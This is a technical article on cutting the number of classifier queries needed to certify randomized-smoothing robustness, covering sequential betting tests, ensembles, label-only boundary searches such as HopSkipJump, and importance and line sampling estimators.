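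The gambler starts with one unit and splits all available money at each query, putting a share s on heads and 1 − s on tails. The wealth is then multiplied by s/p after heads and by (1 − s)/(1 − p) after tails. When p is true, the expected factor is

p · s/p + (1 − p) · (1 − s)/(1 − p) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a non-negative wealth with this property has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The procedure can therefore discard p permanently once the wealth against it reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

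The gambler's wealth grows fastest when the share bet on heads equals the true probability of heads, which the gambler doesn't know. Voráček uses the share (H + 1/2)/(t + 1), where H is the number of heads in the t queries so far. The added half keeps the gambler from betting everything on one outcome and going bankrupt the first time the other occurs. The shares don't depend on the candidate value p, so the same bets test every candidate at once, and the values not yet discarded always form an interval. Testing a single radius only requires tracking the wealth against p_r. The radius is certified once that wealth reaches 1/α while the observed fraction of heads is above p_r.

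If all n answers agree, the wealth against p_r is about p_r⁻ⁿ/√(πn). It reaches 1,000 after 459 queries for a radius of 2σ and after about 8,900 for 3σ, compared with minimums of 301 and 5,100. The theoretical width of the betting intervals contains ln t rather than ln ln t, so these intervals are wider than the union-bound intervals for very large samples. At the sample sizes that matter here, betting did at least as well as the union bound in most of Voráček's tests.

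He compared both sequences with the staged test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, then trained the same network again and repeated the comparison. The table gives the average number of queries per image for the two trained networks.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged test | 1,976 and 4,150 | 3,593 and 2,266 | 4,623 and 4,760 |
| Union bound | 635 and 2,665 | 2,557 and 1,674 | 2,670 and 3,717 |
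| Betting | 531 and 2,206 | 2,169 and 1,665 | 2,130 and 3,932 |

All of these averages are far below 100,000. The staged test needed 1.2 to 3.7 times as many queries as betting, but retraining the network changed betting's average at r = 0.5 by a factor of four. The reduction measured on one network is therefore a poor predictor of the reduction on another. Betting reduced time somewhat less than it reduced queries. For the first network at r = 0.5, betting took 0.05 seconds per image and the staged test took 0.13.

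A confidence sequence can also serve the first task if the user stops once the interval is narrow enough. This takes far more queries than a yes-or-no decision. On the same kind of network, Voráček's betting sequence needed about 47,000 queries on average to reach a width of 0.02 and about 200,000 to reach 0.01. The same width in probability also gives different precision in the radius depending on p_A. Underestimating p_A by 0.01 lowers the radius by 0.03σ at p_A = 0.70 and by 0.80σ at p_A = 0.999, so a sensible stopping rule would limit the width of the interval for the radius.

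### Which inputs stay expensive

The betting game also shows how the cost depends on the input. Suppose the gambler knew p_A and always staked that share on heads. The logarithm of the wealth against p_r would then grow per query by, on average,

D = p_A ln(p_A/p_r) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p_r)),

so the wealth would reach 1/α after about ln(1/α)/D queries. This is essentially Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Voráček uses as an ideal that no practical method can match, because it requires knowing p_A. If p_A = 1, the expression reduces to the minimum derived above. The table applies it to inputs that are truly robust at the target radius, with α = 0.001.

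| Target radius r | All queries agree | True radius 50% above r | True radius 10% above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 40 | 180 | 3,300 |
| 2σ | 301 | 390 | 3,400 |
| 3σ | 5,100 | 5,200 | 19,000 |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 218,000 | 414,000 |

Some inputs still need many queries, including those whose p_A is close to the threshold p_r. Near the threshold, D shrinks with the square of the distance between the two probabilities, so halving the distance quadruples the number of queries. At r = σ the threshold is 0.841. An input with p_A = 0.90 needs about 480 queries, one with 0.85 needs about 24,000, and one with 0.842 needs more than four million. Inputs just below the threshold are just as hard to reject. No stopping rule can avoid this, so in practice the user sets a maximum number of queries and abstains if the result is still undecided when it is reached.

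The other case that needs many samples is a target radius of many σ. The number of samples then hardly depends on how robust the input is, because even when all the answers agree, there must be enough of them to rule out a failure probability as small as 1 − Φ(r/σ), which is 0.00003 at 4σ. Adaptive stopping therefore saves no queries on inputs that qualify for the certificate, only on those that fail early.

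Many inputs belong to neither group, and for them a fixed number of queries gives more certainty than necessary. Voráček gives the example of deciding whether a probability is above or below 0.4 when it is really 0.5. After 1,000 queries, the chance of wrongly placing it below 0.4 is already about two in a billion.

### Base classifiers whose answers vary less

Another way to save queries is to change f so that fewer inputs lie near the threshold. The first step is to train f on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that when a network is trained only on clean images, its predictions can fluctuate strongly under noise, which sharply reduces its certified accuracy.

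Horváth and colleagues went further and replaced the single network with an ensemble, several networks whose class scores are averaged. Their argument concerns the margin, the score of the top class minus the score of a competitor. Under noise the margin varies around a mean, and f gives the wrong answer whenever the margin falls below zero. Averaging k similar networks leaves the mean unchanged but multiplies the variance by

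(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between the networks, from 0 for independent fluctuations to 1 for identical ones. If the mean margin is positive, a smaller variance raises p_A. If it is negative, the ensemble gives the wrong answer more consistently.

Suppose there are two classes, a Gaussian margin whose mean equals its standard deviation, and ζ = 0.5. A single network has p_A = 0.84 and a radius of σ. An ensemble of ten networks reduces the variance to 55% of the single network's, which raises p_A to 0.91 and the radius to 1.35σ. By the formula for D, certifying a radius of 0.9σ would take about 3,100 queries with the single network and 190 with the ensemble. Each ensemble query runs ten networks, so the ensemble would need about 1,900 network evaluations, compared with 3,100 for the single network.

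Horváth and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten 110-layer networks increased the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 from 0.535 to 0.648 when the networks were trained with plain Gaussian noise. For networks trained with stronger methods, the gain was only 3 to 7%. With the same total number of evaluations, an ensemble did better than a single network at most radii. The single network did better only at radii too large for the ensemble's smaller sample to certify.

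To limit the extra computation, they query the networks one at a time and stop if the first few all return the same class. This early exit is part of the definition of f, so the smoothing theorem still applies. With ten networks, an early exit after five and the staged test, they needed up to 55 times fewer samples than the standard 100,000 at r = σ = 0.25, but only about six times fewer at r = 0.75. The resulting certificate applies to the smoothed ensemble and cannot be transferred to any single network.

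A more consistent classifier doesn't always reduce the total number of queries. Horváth and colleagues also tested single networks with consistency training, which penalizes a network for classifying noisy copies of the same image differently. At r = σ, this training raised the staged test's saving from 20-fold to 34-fold. At r = 3σ, the saving fell slightly, from 5.9-fold to 5.3-fold, while the share of images certified correctly rose from 30% to 46%. Fewer images failed in the early stages, which use few queries, and certifying each robust image at 3σ takes thousands.

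Lipschitz constraints reduce the variation more directly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance δ changes its value by at most Lδ. If the margin between the top class and its strongest competitor has constant L, its standard deviation under the smoothing noise is at most Lσ, whatever the input dimension. With a positive mean margin m, the failure probability q is at most exp(−m²/(2L²σ²)), which is 0.011 for m = 3Lσ. Delattre and colleagues observe that networks trained with noise tend to become locally Lipschitz by themselves, and they use this property to derive a larger certified radius. Computing that radius requires a value for L, but they note that finding a network's exact constant is NP-hard and that the available bounds often require heavy computation or are very loose. Someone who only wants to use fewer queries doesn't need L, because sampling measures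 the higher p_A directly.

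## Finding the decision boundary and what the search costs

The methods so far all query f in random directions and reduce only the number of queries. A boundary-guided scheme first uses queries or gradient computations to locate the decision boundary of f near x. This helps only if the direction it finds saves more queries than the search used. The possible saving depends on how random noise meets the boundary.

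### Random noise and a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from x, and let v be its unit normal. A noisy copy x + ε crosses the boundary when vᵀε, the component of the noise along the normal, exceeds r. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so p_A = Φ(r/σ). The other d − 1 components move the copy parallel to the boundary and do not affect p_A.

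In the earlier example with d = 3,072, σ = 0.5 and r = 1, the noise has a length of about 27.7, but its component along the normal is typically 0.5, so only 2.3% of the copies cross the decision boundary.

Random noise is therefore almost perpendicular to the normal. The cosine of the angle between them is typically 0.018, so the noise is about one degree from perpendicular. Even the noise vectors that cross the boundary make an average angle of about 87.5 degrees with the normal. The nearest boundary point is 1.0 away, but a ray whose cosine with the normal is 0.018 meets the boundary only after a distance of 55. The noise covers half that distance.

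Real networks seem to have roughly flat decision boundaries. If a boundary is flat, the σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified equals the distance to the boundary divided by 2.33. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tests this relation on image classifiers by comparing this σ with the distance at which a gradient attack reaches the boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with a boundary farther away than its errors in noise would suggest. In two-dimensional slices through image space, an error found with random noise and an error found by the attack lay in the same connected region, which looked like a half-space. However, such a slice cannot rule out slight curvature in the thousands of other dimensions, which can change q considerably.

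### Directional simulation

Engineers can estimate the failure probability of structures with directional simulation, which uses the split of noise into length and direction. *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (Cheng, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) describes one version of this method.

1. Draw a direction u uniformly from the unit sphere.
2. Search along the ray from x in direction u for the distance t(u) at which the system starts to fail. For a classifier, this is where f stops returning c_A.
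3. Compute the probability that the noise is longer than t(u). This is q(u) = 1 − F(t(u)²/σ²), where F is the distribution function of a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the values of q(u).

The third step replaces random lengths with an exact integral, so only the choice of direction still adds variance. The formula assumes that the output of f changes only once along the ray.

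For a flat boundary at distance 2σ in two dimensions, the variance per direction in boundary-guided sampling is about one-twelfth of the variance per random query. For the same boundary in 3,072 dimensions, it is only about 3.5% lower.

The gain disappears because the length of the noise hardly varies. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, call this the "thin shell" phenomenon. With high probability, a Gaussian vector lies within a constant distance of a sphere of radius σ√d, however large d is. In the example, the length has a mean of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35, or 1.3% of the mean. Practically all noise along a given ray therefore crosses a boundary at distance 25, and practically none crosses one at distance 30. So q(u) is almost always close to 0 or 1, and a single query at a random length would give nearly the same information.

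Zhang and colleagues respond to the thin shell by designing smoothing noise more concentrated near the centre, but this changes g and does not make the Gaussian p_A easier to estimate.

A line search also requires queries. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) reduces their number by searching only the interval that contains nearly all possible lengths, here from about 26.6 to 28.8. One query at the outer end is enough for the 97.3% of directions in which the boundary lies farther away. A second query at the inner end is enough for most of the others, and about 0.8% of all directions need further search. If those take five more queries each, the average is 1.07 queries per direction, but a 3.5% reduction in variance compensates for only 1.04. Directional simulation is therefore slightly worse than random sampling in this example.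 For a boundary at 4σ, few directions need a second query and the variance falls by about 12%, which is still a small gain.

Cheng and colleagues give a more general reason why the method is weak in high dimensions. Covering the sphere takes a very large number of directions, and most of them point to unimportant regions. Their method, SDIS, starts by increasing the noise until failures are common, and keeps the directions of the samples that fail. In the example, tripling the noise raises the share of copies that cross the boundary from 2.3% to 25%, but it lowers the average cosine between the crossing copies' directions and the normal from 0.043 to 0.023. Failures are therefore found faster with larger noise, but each one gives less information about where the boundary is nearest. SDIS has to reduce the noise in stages and move its samples towards more relevant directions at each stage.

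### What random directions miss

*Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Li, 2022) shows how different a chosen direction can be from a random one. Its networks are surrogate models, which approximate a slow physical simulation. The input is the stiffness of a plate at 64 × 64 points, and the output is the plate's displacement or stress under a load. This is a regression task with no classes, decision boundary or p_A, so Zhang and Li measured the squared difference between the network's output and the simulator's.

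In one experiment, researchers perturbed each of 50 test inputs in 100 random directions and along the gradient of the network's error, using the same perturbation length. For the smallest perturbations, the errors in random and gradient directions overlapped substantially. When the perturbations were 10 or 100 times larger, the average logarithm of the error in the gradient direction exceeded the largest logarithm of the error among all 5,000 random perturbations.

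Over the full test set, gradient perturbations of the middle size raised the mean squared error from 112 to 1,806 for displacement and from 856 to 7,813 for stress. Perturbations computed from a different, adversarially trained network left both errors almost unchanged. A direction that harms one network may therefore not harm another, so anyone using a direction from a similar model would have to check that it works.

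Zhang and Li conclude that standard Monte Carlo sampling can grossly underestimate the error in some directions. This is a problem for finding the worst perturbation but not for estimating q, which is by definition an average over random noise. Consistent with this, when they used the network to estimate the average output under random perturbations, its relative error was 0.001, the same as on the unperturbed data.

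### Finding the nearest boundary point with gradients

A boundary-guided scheme usually looks for the boundary point closest to x. Among all points on or beyond the boundary, this one has the highest density under the Gaussian noise, so rare-event researchers call it the most probable failure point or the design point. If the boundary is smooth, the line from x to this point is normal to the boundary, so one search can provide both the distance r and the direction v.

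If the model's internals are accessible, gradients make the search cheap. Let S(z) be the highest score of any class other than c_A minus the score of c_A, so that S is zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. The gradient of S at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, so one gradient computation gives the exact normal there. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, analyse a procedure that starts from any point z with S(z) > 0 and repeats two steps:

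1. Step from the current boundary point along the gradient of S, into the region of the wrong class.
2. Search along the straight line from the new point back to x, and stop where S is zero.

The second step usually ends closer to x than before because the first step turned the line towards the normal. For two classes and a smooth S, the line from x to the boundary point provably becomes parallel to the gradient. The gap between the cosine of their angle and 1 shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t over t iterations. However, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may be the nearest point on one part of the boundary while another part lies closer to x.

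The distance r also gives a quick approximation to the failure probability, q ≈ Φ(−r/σ), which treats the boundary as flat. Engineers call this the first-order reliability method. Cheng and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear or high-dimensional problems. The approximation cannot support a certificate, because the calculation does not limit how far the true q can exceed it.

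### Finding it from labels alone

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright built the HopSkipJump attack for models that return only a class label. It estimates the gradient from those labels, without access to scores or weights.

1. Blend x with uniform noise, increasing the share of noise until f changes its answer.
2. Halve the line between the misclassified point and x repeatedly, keeping the half in which the answer changes, until the misclassified end lies almost on the boundary.
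3. Query B points at a small distance δ from this boundary point, in random directions. Add up the directions that give a wrong class and subtract those that give c_A. The sum points approximately along the normal.
4. Step along the estimated normal, halving the step until the new point is misclassified. Then return to step 2.

For d = 3,072, the binary search in step 2 takes only 18 queries to reach the recommended precision, which is about six millionths of the line's length. The attack needs this precision because its recommended δ is only 1/3,072 of that length. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, so a move of length δ changes the distance to the boundary by only about six millionths of the line's length. If the starting point were much farther than that from the boundary, nearly all the queries in step 3 would return the same class and give no information about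 the normal.

A small δ also limits the effect of curvature. On a curved boundary, some steps nearly perpendicular to the normal end on the wrong side, and the upper bound on the resulting bias grows with the square of δ. In practice, the size of δ seems to matter much less. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, increased it by several orders of magnitude and found that HopSkipJump performed about as well on ordinary networks.

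Most of the queries go to re-estimating the normal at every iteration. HopSkipJump uses 100 queries for the first estimate and gradually more for later ones. The table shows the median distance between the original image and the misclassified image HopSkipJump found, when any wrong class counted as a success. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Data and network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
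|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer network | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer network | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

After 1,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 distance is still more than four times its value after 20,000. On ImageNet, the attack had not converged after 25,000 queries. By comparison, Voráček's betting procedure needed an average of roughly 500 to 4,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image to determine whether a chosen radius held. The networks and noise levels differ, but a label-only search can use more queries than the entire certification it is meant to speed up.

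Chen, Jordan and Wainwright needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 for an attack aimed at a particular wrong class to match the distance of a standard gradient attack. A model's owner normally has its gradients and can avoid these queries.

### How accurately labels reveal the normal

A query near the boundary reveals whether a direction leads towards the wrong class, but not how directly. This limits the accuracy of the estimated normal. Suppose that the B query directions are mutually perpendicular and start exactly on the boundary. As δ approaches zero, the expected cosine between the estimated and true normals is

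c √(B/d),

where the constant c depends on d and lies between 2/π and 1. For B = 1,000 and d = 3,072, the expected cosine is at most 0.57. In high dimensions c is close to √(2/π), or 0.80, so the actual value is about 0.46, an angle of 63 degrees. Even a complete set of 3,072 perpendicular directions gives a cosine of only 0.80, because the labels provide the sign of each component and not its size.

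Some gradient attacks also discard the magnitude of each gradient entry and keep only its sign. In Zhang and Li's displacement data, a sign-only perturbation raised the mean squared error to 1,013, while a full-gradient perturbation of the same length raised it to 1,806.

Independent random directions overlap slightly, which makes them less efficient than perpendicular ones. For these, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the approximation

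expected cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(Bα²)),

where α² measures how much each label reveals about the normal. It equals 2/π for a search that starts exactly on a flat boundary and receives error-free labels. With d = 3,072, a sample of 1,000 queries gives a cosine of 0.41, and a cosine of 0.9 takes about 20,600 queries. One gradient computation replaces all of them. The cosine matters because a misaligned direction reduces how much variance a guided scheme can remove.

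Queries around x itself also give information about the normal, because the noise vectors that cross the boundary lean slightly towards it. For the flat boundary at 2σ, a comparable calculation shows that each such query is worth about one fifth of a query at the boundary. The 100 queries that CERTIFY uses to guess the top class give a cosine of about 0.07 with the normal, which makes them practically useless for finding a direction. The 100,000 certification queries would give about 0.90, but by then the certificate is already complete.

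Searching fewer dimensions can reduce the number of queries needed, and some label-only attacks do this by restricting their queries to smooth, low-frequency image patterns. If the search covers only m dimensions, the expected cosine for perpendicular directions becomes ρ c √(B/m), where ρ is the cosine between the true normal and its closest direction within those dimensions. For example, halving the resolution of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 768 dimensions. With 768 queries, the restricted search reaches an expected cosine of 0.80ρ and the full search reaches 0.40, so the restriction helps if ρ exceeds one half. The user cannot know ρ without knowing the true normal.

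### The boundary of f and the boundary of g

With two classes, the decision boundary of the smoothed classifier g consists of the points where f returns each class with probability one half under the smoothing noise. This boundary coincides with that of f if f is linear, but differs from it if the boundary of f is curved. In high dimensions, even slight curvature can make the difference large.

Suppose f returns c_A inside a sphere of radius 2,000, and x lies inside it, 1.0 from the surface. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a copy of x about 27.7 sideways, where the sphere has bent inwards by 27.7²/(2 × 2,000) = 0.19. The copy therefore crosses the surface if the noise component along the normal exceeds about 0.81. The failure probability q is 0.053, whereas the flat approximation gives 0.023. If the boundary instead bends away from x by the same amount, the copy crosses only if that component exceeds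 about 1.19, and q is 0.009. The boundary of g is about 0.81 from x in the first case and 1.19 in the second, although the boundary of f is 1.0 away in both. An estimate of q based only on the nearest point of f's boundary and its normal would be wrong by a factor of more than two in either case, even if both were known exactly.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, explain the shift with a formula from structural engineering, the second-order reliability method:

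q ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ).

Here β = r/σ, and the product runs over the d − 1 principal curvatures κᵢ of f's boundary, with σ as the unit of length. Curvatures are negative if the boundary bends around x. For the two spheres, the formula gives 0.049 and 0.011, close to the values above. Each factor is almost exactly 1, but there are 3,071 of them. The boundary would look flat in a two-dimensional picture. Some certificates use curvature to claim a larger radius, which requires further sampling.

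Maho and colleagues also measured the shift on a real network. They used gradients to find a misclassified version of an ImageNet image on the boundary of a ResNet-50 classifier, then continued in the same direction and crossed the boundary of g only after a further distance of about 4.0. This is one image, so it shows the gap can be large but not how large it usually is.

The boundary to search for therefore depends on the purpose. Estimating q at x requires finding directions in which f fails, so the search should query f directly. Looking for a perturbation that breaks a certificate requires finding the boundary of g, which is much harder.

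The search is harder because each query of g is a majority vote over n noisy copies, so a point near the boundary of g can receive different answers on different calls. For a flat boundary, votes are unreliable within a distance of roughly 1.25σ/√n, which is 0.06 for σ = 0.5 and n = 100. Maho and colleagues ran binary searches on such a classifier and found that the end points scattered widely, concentrating around the boundary of g only when n was large. Each step also uses n queries of f, so with n = 100 an 18-step search takes 1,800 queries instead of 18.

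A search that ends away from the boundary spoils the estimate of the normal. Maho and colleagues report that HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because every point it queried around the supposed boundary got the same class. The smoothing noise itself did less damage, and normals estimated with and without it agreed very well when the perturbations were larger than the noise. On a flat boundary, estimating the normal from single noisy answers takes 1 + σ²/s² times as many queries as without smoothing, where σ and s are the standard deviations of the smoothing noise and the perturbations in each coordinate. The factor is 2 when the perturbations are as large as the smoothing noise, and 101 when they are a tenth as large.

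Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built PopSkipJump to handle random answers. An ordinary binary search discards half of the line after every answer, so one wrong answer can exclude the true boundary for good. In their tests on handwritten digits, changing 5% of the answers at random more than tripled the distance of the images HopSkipJump found. PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of c_A follows an S-shaped curve along the line, and updates its estimate of the curve after every query. It queries the point expected to be most informative, and stops when further queries on the line would outnumber the queries they save in estimating the normal. It kept HopSkipJump's original accuracy on several kinds of randomized classifier, including one that adds Gaussian noise to each input. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries.

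These difficulties make attack distances a poor guide to how tight a certificate is. Even with up to 2,000 calls to the smoothed classifier, the perturbations Maho and colleagues found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Their attacks did worse when each vote used fewer samples, although using fewer samples does not move the boundary of g. Cohen and colleagues' gradient-based attack succeeded within twice the certified radius for about half of their inputs. The two studies used different networks and noise levels, but the weakness of the label-only search probably explains much of the factor of 30.

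### When the boundary has several nearby pieces

Using only the nearest boundary point can also overestimate p_A when f has other failure regions around x. Suppose ten flat pieces of boundary surround x, all at distance 1.0 and with mutually perpendicular normals. With σ = 0.5, noise crosses any one piece with probability 0.023, but crosses at least one of the ten with probability 0.21. The true p_A is therefore 0.79, which certifies a radius of 0.41. A search that found one piece and treated it as the whole boundary would give p_A = 0.977 and a radius of 1.0. That radius would be too large if all ten pieces led to the same wrong class, because a perturbation of length 0.79 that moves equally towards all of them reaches the boundary of g.

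Repeating the search from different starting points may find more pieces of the boundary, but it cannot prove that none is missing. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright acknowledge that HopSkipJump may get trapped in a poor local minimum when it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Gradient searches have a similar weakness because they follow the local slope of the scores, and the steepest slope at x need not lead to the nearest boundary.

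Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, show that a steep slope can badly distort an estimate of failure probability. Their test problem has two Gaussian variables and two failure regions. One region begins four standard deviations from the centre and holds about 99% of the failure probability. The other begins at five standard deviations, but the score that signals failure initially falls faster in its direction. They applied subset simulation, a standard method that repeatedly keeps the samples with the lowest scores and generates new samples from them. In a typical run, all the samples moved towards the less probable region, so the estimate missed almost the entire failure probability.

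Over 10,000 runs with 500 samples per stage, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, but individual runs were typically off by a factor of nearly 80. The average was accurate only because occasional large overestimates offset the many runs that missed the main region. Someone certifying one input has a single run, so they cannot rely on errors averaging out.

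Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the space into cones of directions and keeps samples in each cone. When the division separated the two regions, the typical error fell to a factor of about three, with roughly the same number of evaluations. A different division left both regions within reach of the same cone, and the error was as large as before. Both results are for failure probabilities in two dimensions, where a few cones cover all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, even splitting each axis at zero would create 2^3072 cones, so a user would need to know roughly where f fails before choosing the division.

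## Sampling along a direction that leads to the boundary

Suppose a search has found a unit vector u that points towards the decision boundary, and a rough distance to the boundary. Four estimators use this information without assuming that the boundary is flat or that u is exactly normal to it. All four estimate the failure probability q under the original smoothing noise, and they are unbiased for any u, although a poor u makes them less accurate.

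Distances here are in units of σ, so a noisy copy is x + σz, where each coordinate of z is a standard Gaussian. I(z) is 1 if f returns a class other than c_A at that copy and 0 otherwise, so q is the mean of I(z). The boundary has normal v and lies at distance t = r/σ from x, and c is the cosine of the angle between u and v. The component of the noise along u, y = uᵀz, is a standard Gaussian independent of the part of z perpendicular to u.

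The gain of an estimator is the variance of random sampling, q(1 − q) per query, divided by the estimator's variance per query. An estimator with a gain of 10 needs a tenth as many queries as random sampling for the same accuracy.

### FORM and SORM, which use no sampling

Replacing the failure region with a simple shape and calculating that shape's probability takes the least computation. The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary as flat at the most probable failure point, which gives q ≈ Φ(−t). The second-order reliability method (SORM) uses a quadratic surface there, which leads to the curvature formula that Maho and colleagues applied to smoothing. *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) warns that both methods can fail with nonlinear systems or several failure regions.

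FORM can err in either direction. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) explains that the estimate Φ(−t) is an upper bound on q if the failure region is convex, because the half-space beyond the flat boundary then contains the whole region. An overestimate of q would be safe for a certificate, but nobody can check convexity for a neural network with thousands of inputs. In the earlier example where f fails everywhere outside a sphere, the failure region is not convex, and FORM underestimates q, giving 0.023 when q is 0.053.

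*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives an example with two variables, where the important part of the boundary is roughly a quarter circle of radius 4.26. A standard FORM program made 122 calls, stopped at a point 4.38 from the centre and estimated a probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. The region beyond such a quarter circle has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, five times the estimate. Finding the nearest boundary point, at a distance of 4.26, would have given 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so most of the error comes from treating the boundary as flat.

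Sampling can correct such errors. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), Hohenbichler and Rackwitz improved FORM and SORM estimates with importance sampling. Importance sampling is also the best-known way to use a direction in smoothing.

### Importance sampling from a shifted Gaussian

This method moves the noise towards the boundary and uses importance weights to correct for the move.

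1. Draw standard Gaussian noise and add s u to it, where s is the length of the shift. Call the result z.
2. Query f at x + σz.
3. Compute the importance weight w(z) = exp(−s y + s²/2), where y = uᵀz.
4. Average w(z) I(z) over all queries.

The shifted density cancels in the expected value of w(z) I(z), which leaves the integral of I(z) over the smoothing noise, and this integral equals q. A shifted Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so it meets the condition *CAMERA* (2022) gives for an unbiased estimate, which is that the sampling density is positive wherever failures can occur. Each sample takes one query, and calculating its weight takes almost no computation.

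The weight depends on z only through y, so the input dimension does not matter. It does matter if one widens the noise instead. In the two-variable example, importance sampling with a standard deviation of about three gave a good estimate after 5,000 calls. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing the standard deviation by only 10% produces weights whose mean square is about 10²⁰, so a few enormous weights would determine the estimate.

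For a flat boundary with u = v and s = t, the variance has a closed form. The second moment (the mean of the squared terms) is the mean of w²I under the shifted noise, which equals the mean of wI under the smoothing noise. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, it is

∫ exp(−ty + t²/2) φ(y) dy, taken from y = t to infinity.

Completing the square turns the integrand into exp(t²) φ(y + t), so the second moment is

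e^(t²) Φ(−2t),

and the variance per query is e^(t²) Φ(−2t) − Φ(−t)².

| Distance t | Failure probability q | Second moment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.204 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.0618 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.00173 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 7.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 218 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁹ | 7,000 |

The method therefore helps most with inputs far from the boundary, because random noise already produces many failures near the boundary. Shifting by slightly more than t raises the gain from 2.0 to 2.5 at t = 0.5 and from 218 to 222 at t = 3.

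### What a misaligned shift costs

If u is not exactly normal to the boundary, the same calculation applies with one change. The weight now moves the mean of the noise by −t u, which changes the component along the true normal v by only −tc. The second moment of a full-length shift becomes

e^(t²) Φ(−t(1 + c)).

Small errors in the direction can greatly reduce the gain. At t = 3, the gain falls from 218 to 29 when the cosine between the chosen and correct directions is 0.9, and disappears when it is about 0.70. At 0.5, the second moment is about 20 times that of random sampling, so the user would need about 20 times as many queries. A misaligned shift moves the noise sideways as well as towards the boundary, and the sideways part makes the weights vary without producing more failures.

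A shorter shift avoids most of this loss. For a shift of length s, the second moment is

e^(s²) Φ(−(t + cs)),

which is smallest when s is slightly above ct/(2 − c²). The table compares the two choices at t = 3.

| Cosine c | Gain, full-length shift | Best shift length | Gain, best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 3.15 | 222 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 2.4 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
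| 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

The last row is for a normal estimated from 1,000 label-only queries on a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting the samples along such a direction can reduce the number of queries by about a third if the shift is short, but increases it 70-fold if the shift reaches the boundary. The best length depends on c, which the user doesn't know, so a shift that is too short is safer than one that is too long.

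Another safeguard is to draw half the samples from the smoothing noise and half from the shifted noise, and to compute the weights from the density of this mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, so the second moment is at most twice that of random sampling, however bad u is. With a perfect direction at t = 3, the mixture still has a gain of at least 95.

### Line sampling

Line sampling replaces the random component along u with an exact calculation.

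1. Draw z at random and remove its component along u. The remainder, z⊥, is a random sideways offset.
2. On the line through x + σz⊥ in direction u, find the distance b at which f stops returning c_A.
3. Compute Φ(−b), the probability that the component along u exceeds b.
4. Average Φ(−b) over many lines.

Since y is independent of z⊥, Φ(−b) is the exact failure probability given the offset, and its average over random offsets is q. This holds for any u if f changes its output only once along each line. If f fails between b₁ and b₂ and returns c_A again beyond b₂, the correct probability for that line is Φ(−b₁) − Φ(−b₂), and a search that stops at the first crossing would overestimate q. A search that misses a short stretch of failures would underestimate q.

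If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, b is the same on every line, so one line gives q exactly. Unlike directional simulation, which integrates over the length of the noise, line sampling integrates over the component of the noise that determines whether the copy crosses the boundary.

The method also handles the curvature that made FORM inaccurate. In the sphere example, the distance b to the boundary is about 0.81 along each line and varies by only about 0.005 between lines. A single line therefore estimates q = 0.053 with a relative error of about 2%. Random sampling would need about 45,000 queries to reach the same accuracy. Real boundaries can curve differently in different directions, and b will then vary more.

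Line sampling's variance per line is the probability that two points placed independently on the same random line both fail, minus q². That probability cannot exceed q, so a line is always at least as informative as a random query. However, when t = 3, finding b precisely enough to know Φ(−b) within 1% takes about ten queries per line. Bisection never locates b exactly, but using the end of the final interval closer to x biases the estimate of q upward, which is the safe direction.

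### Stratifying the component along the direction

Stratification divides the values of y into intervals, called strata, whose probabilities are known exactly. The user draws n_k noisy copies with y in stratum k, records the fraction F_k that fail, and computes

q̂ = Σ p_k F_k,

where p_k is the probability of the stratum. Each F_k is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability within its stratum, so by the law of total probability the weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of q. To draw y between a and b, one takes a uniform random number between Φ(a) and Φ(b) and applies Φ⁻¹. The rest of the noise is drawn as usual. Each copy takes one query.

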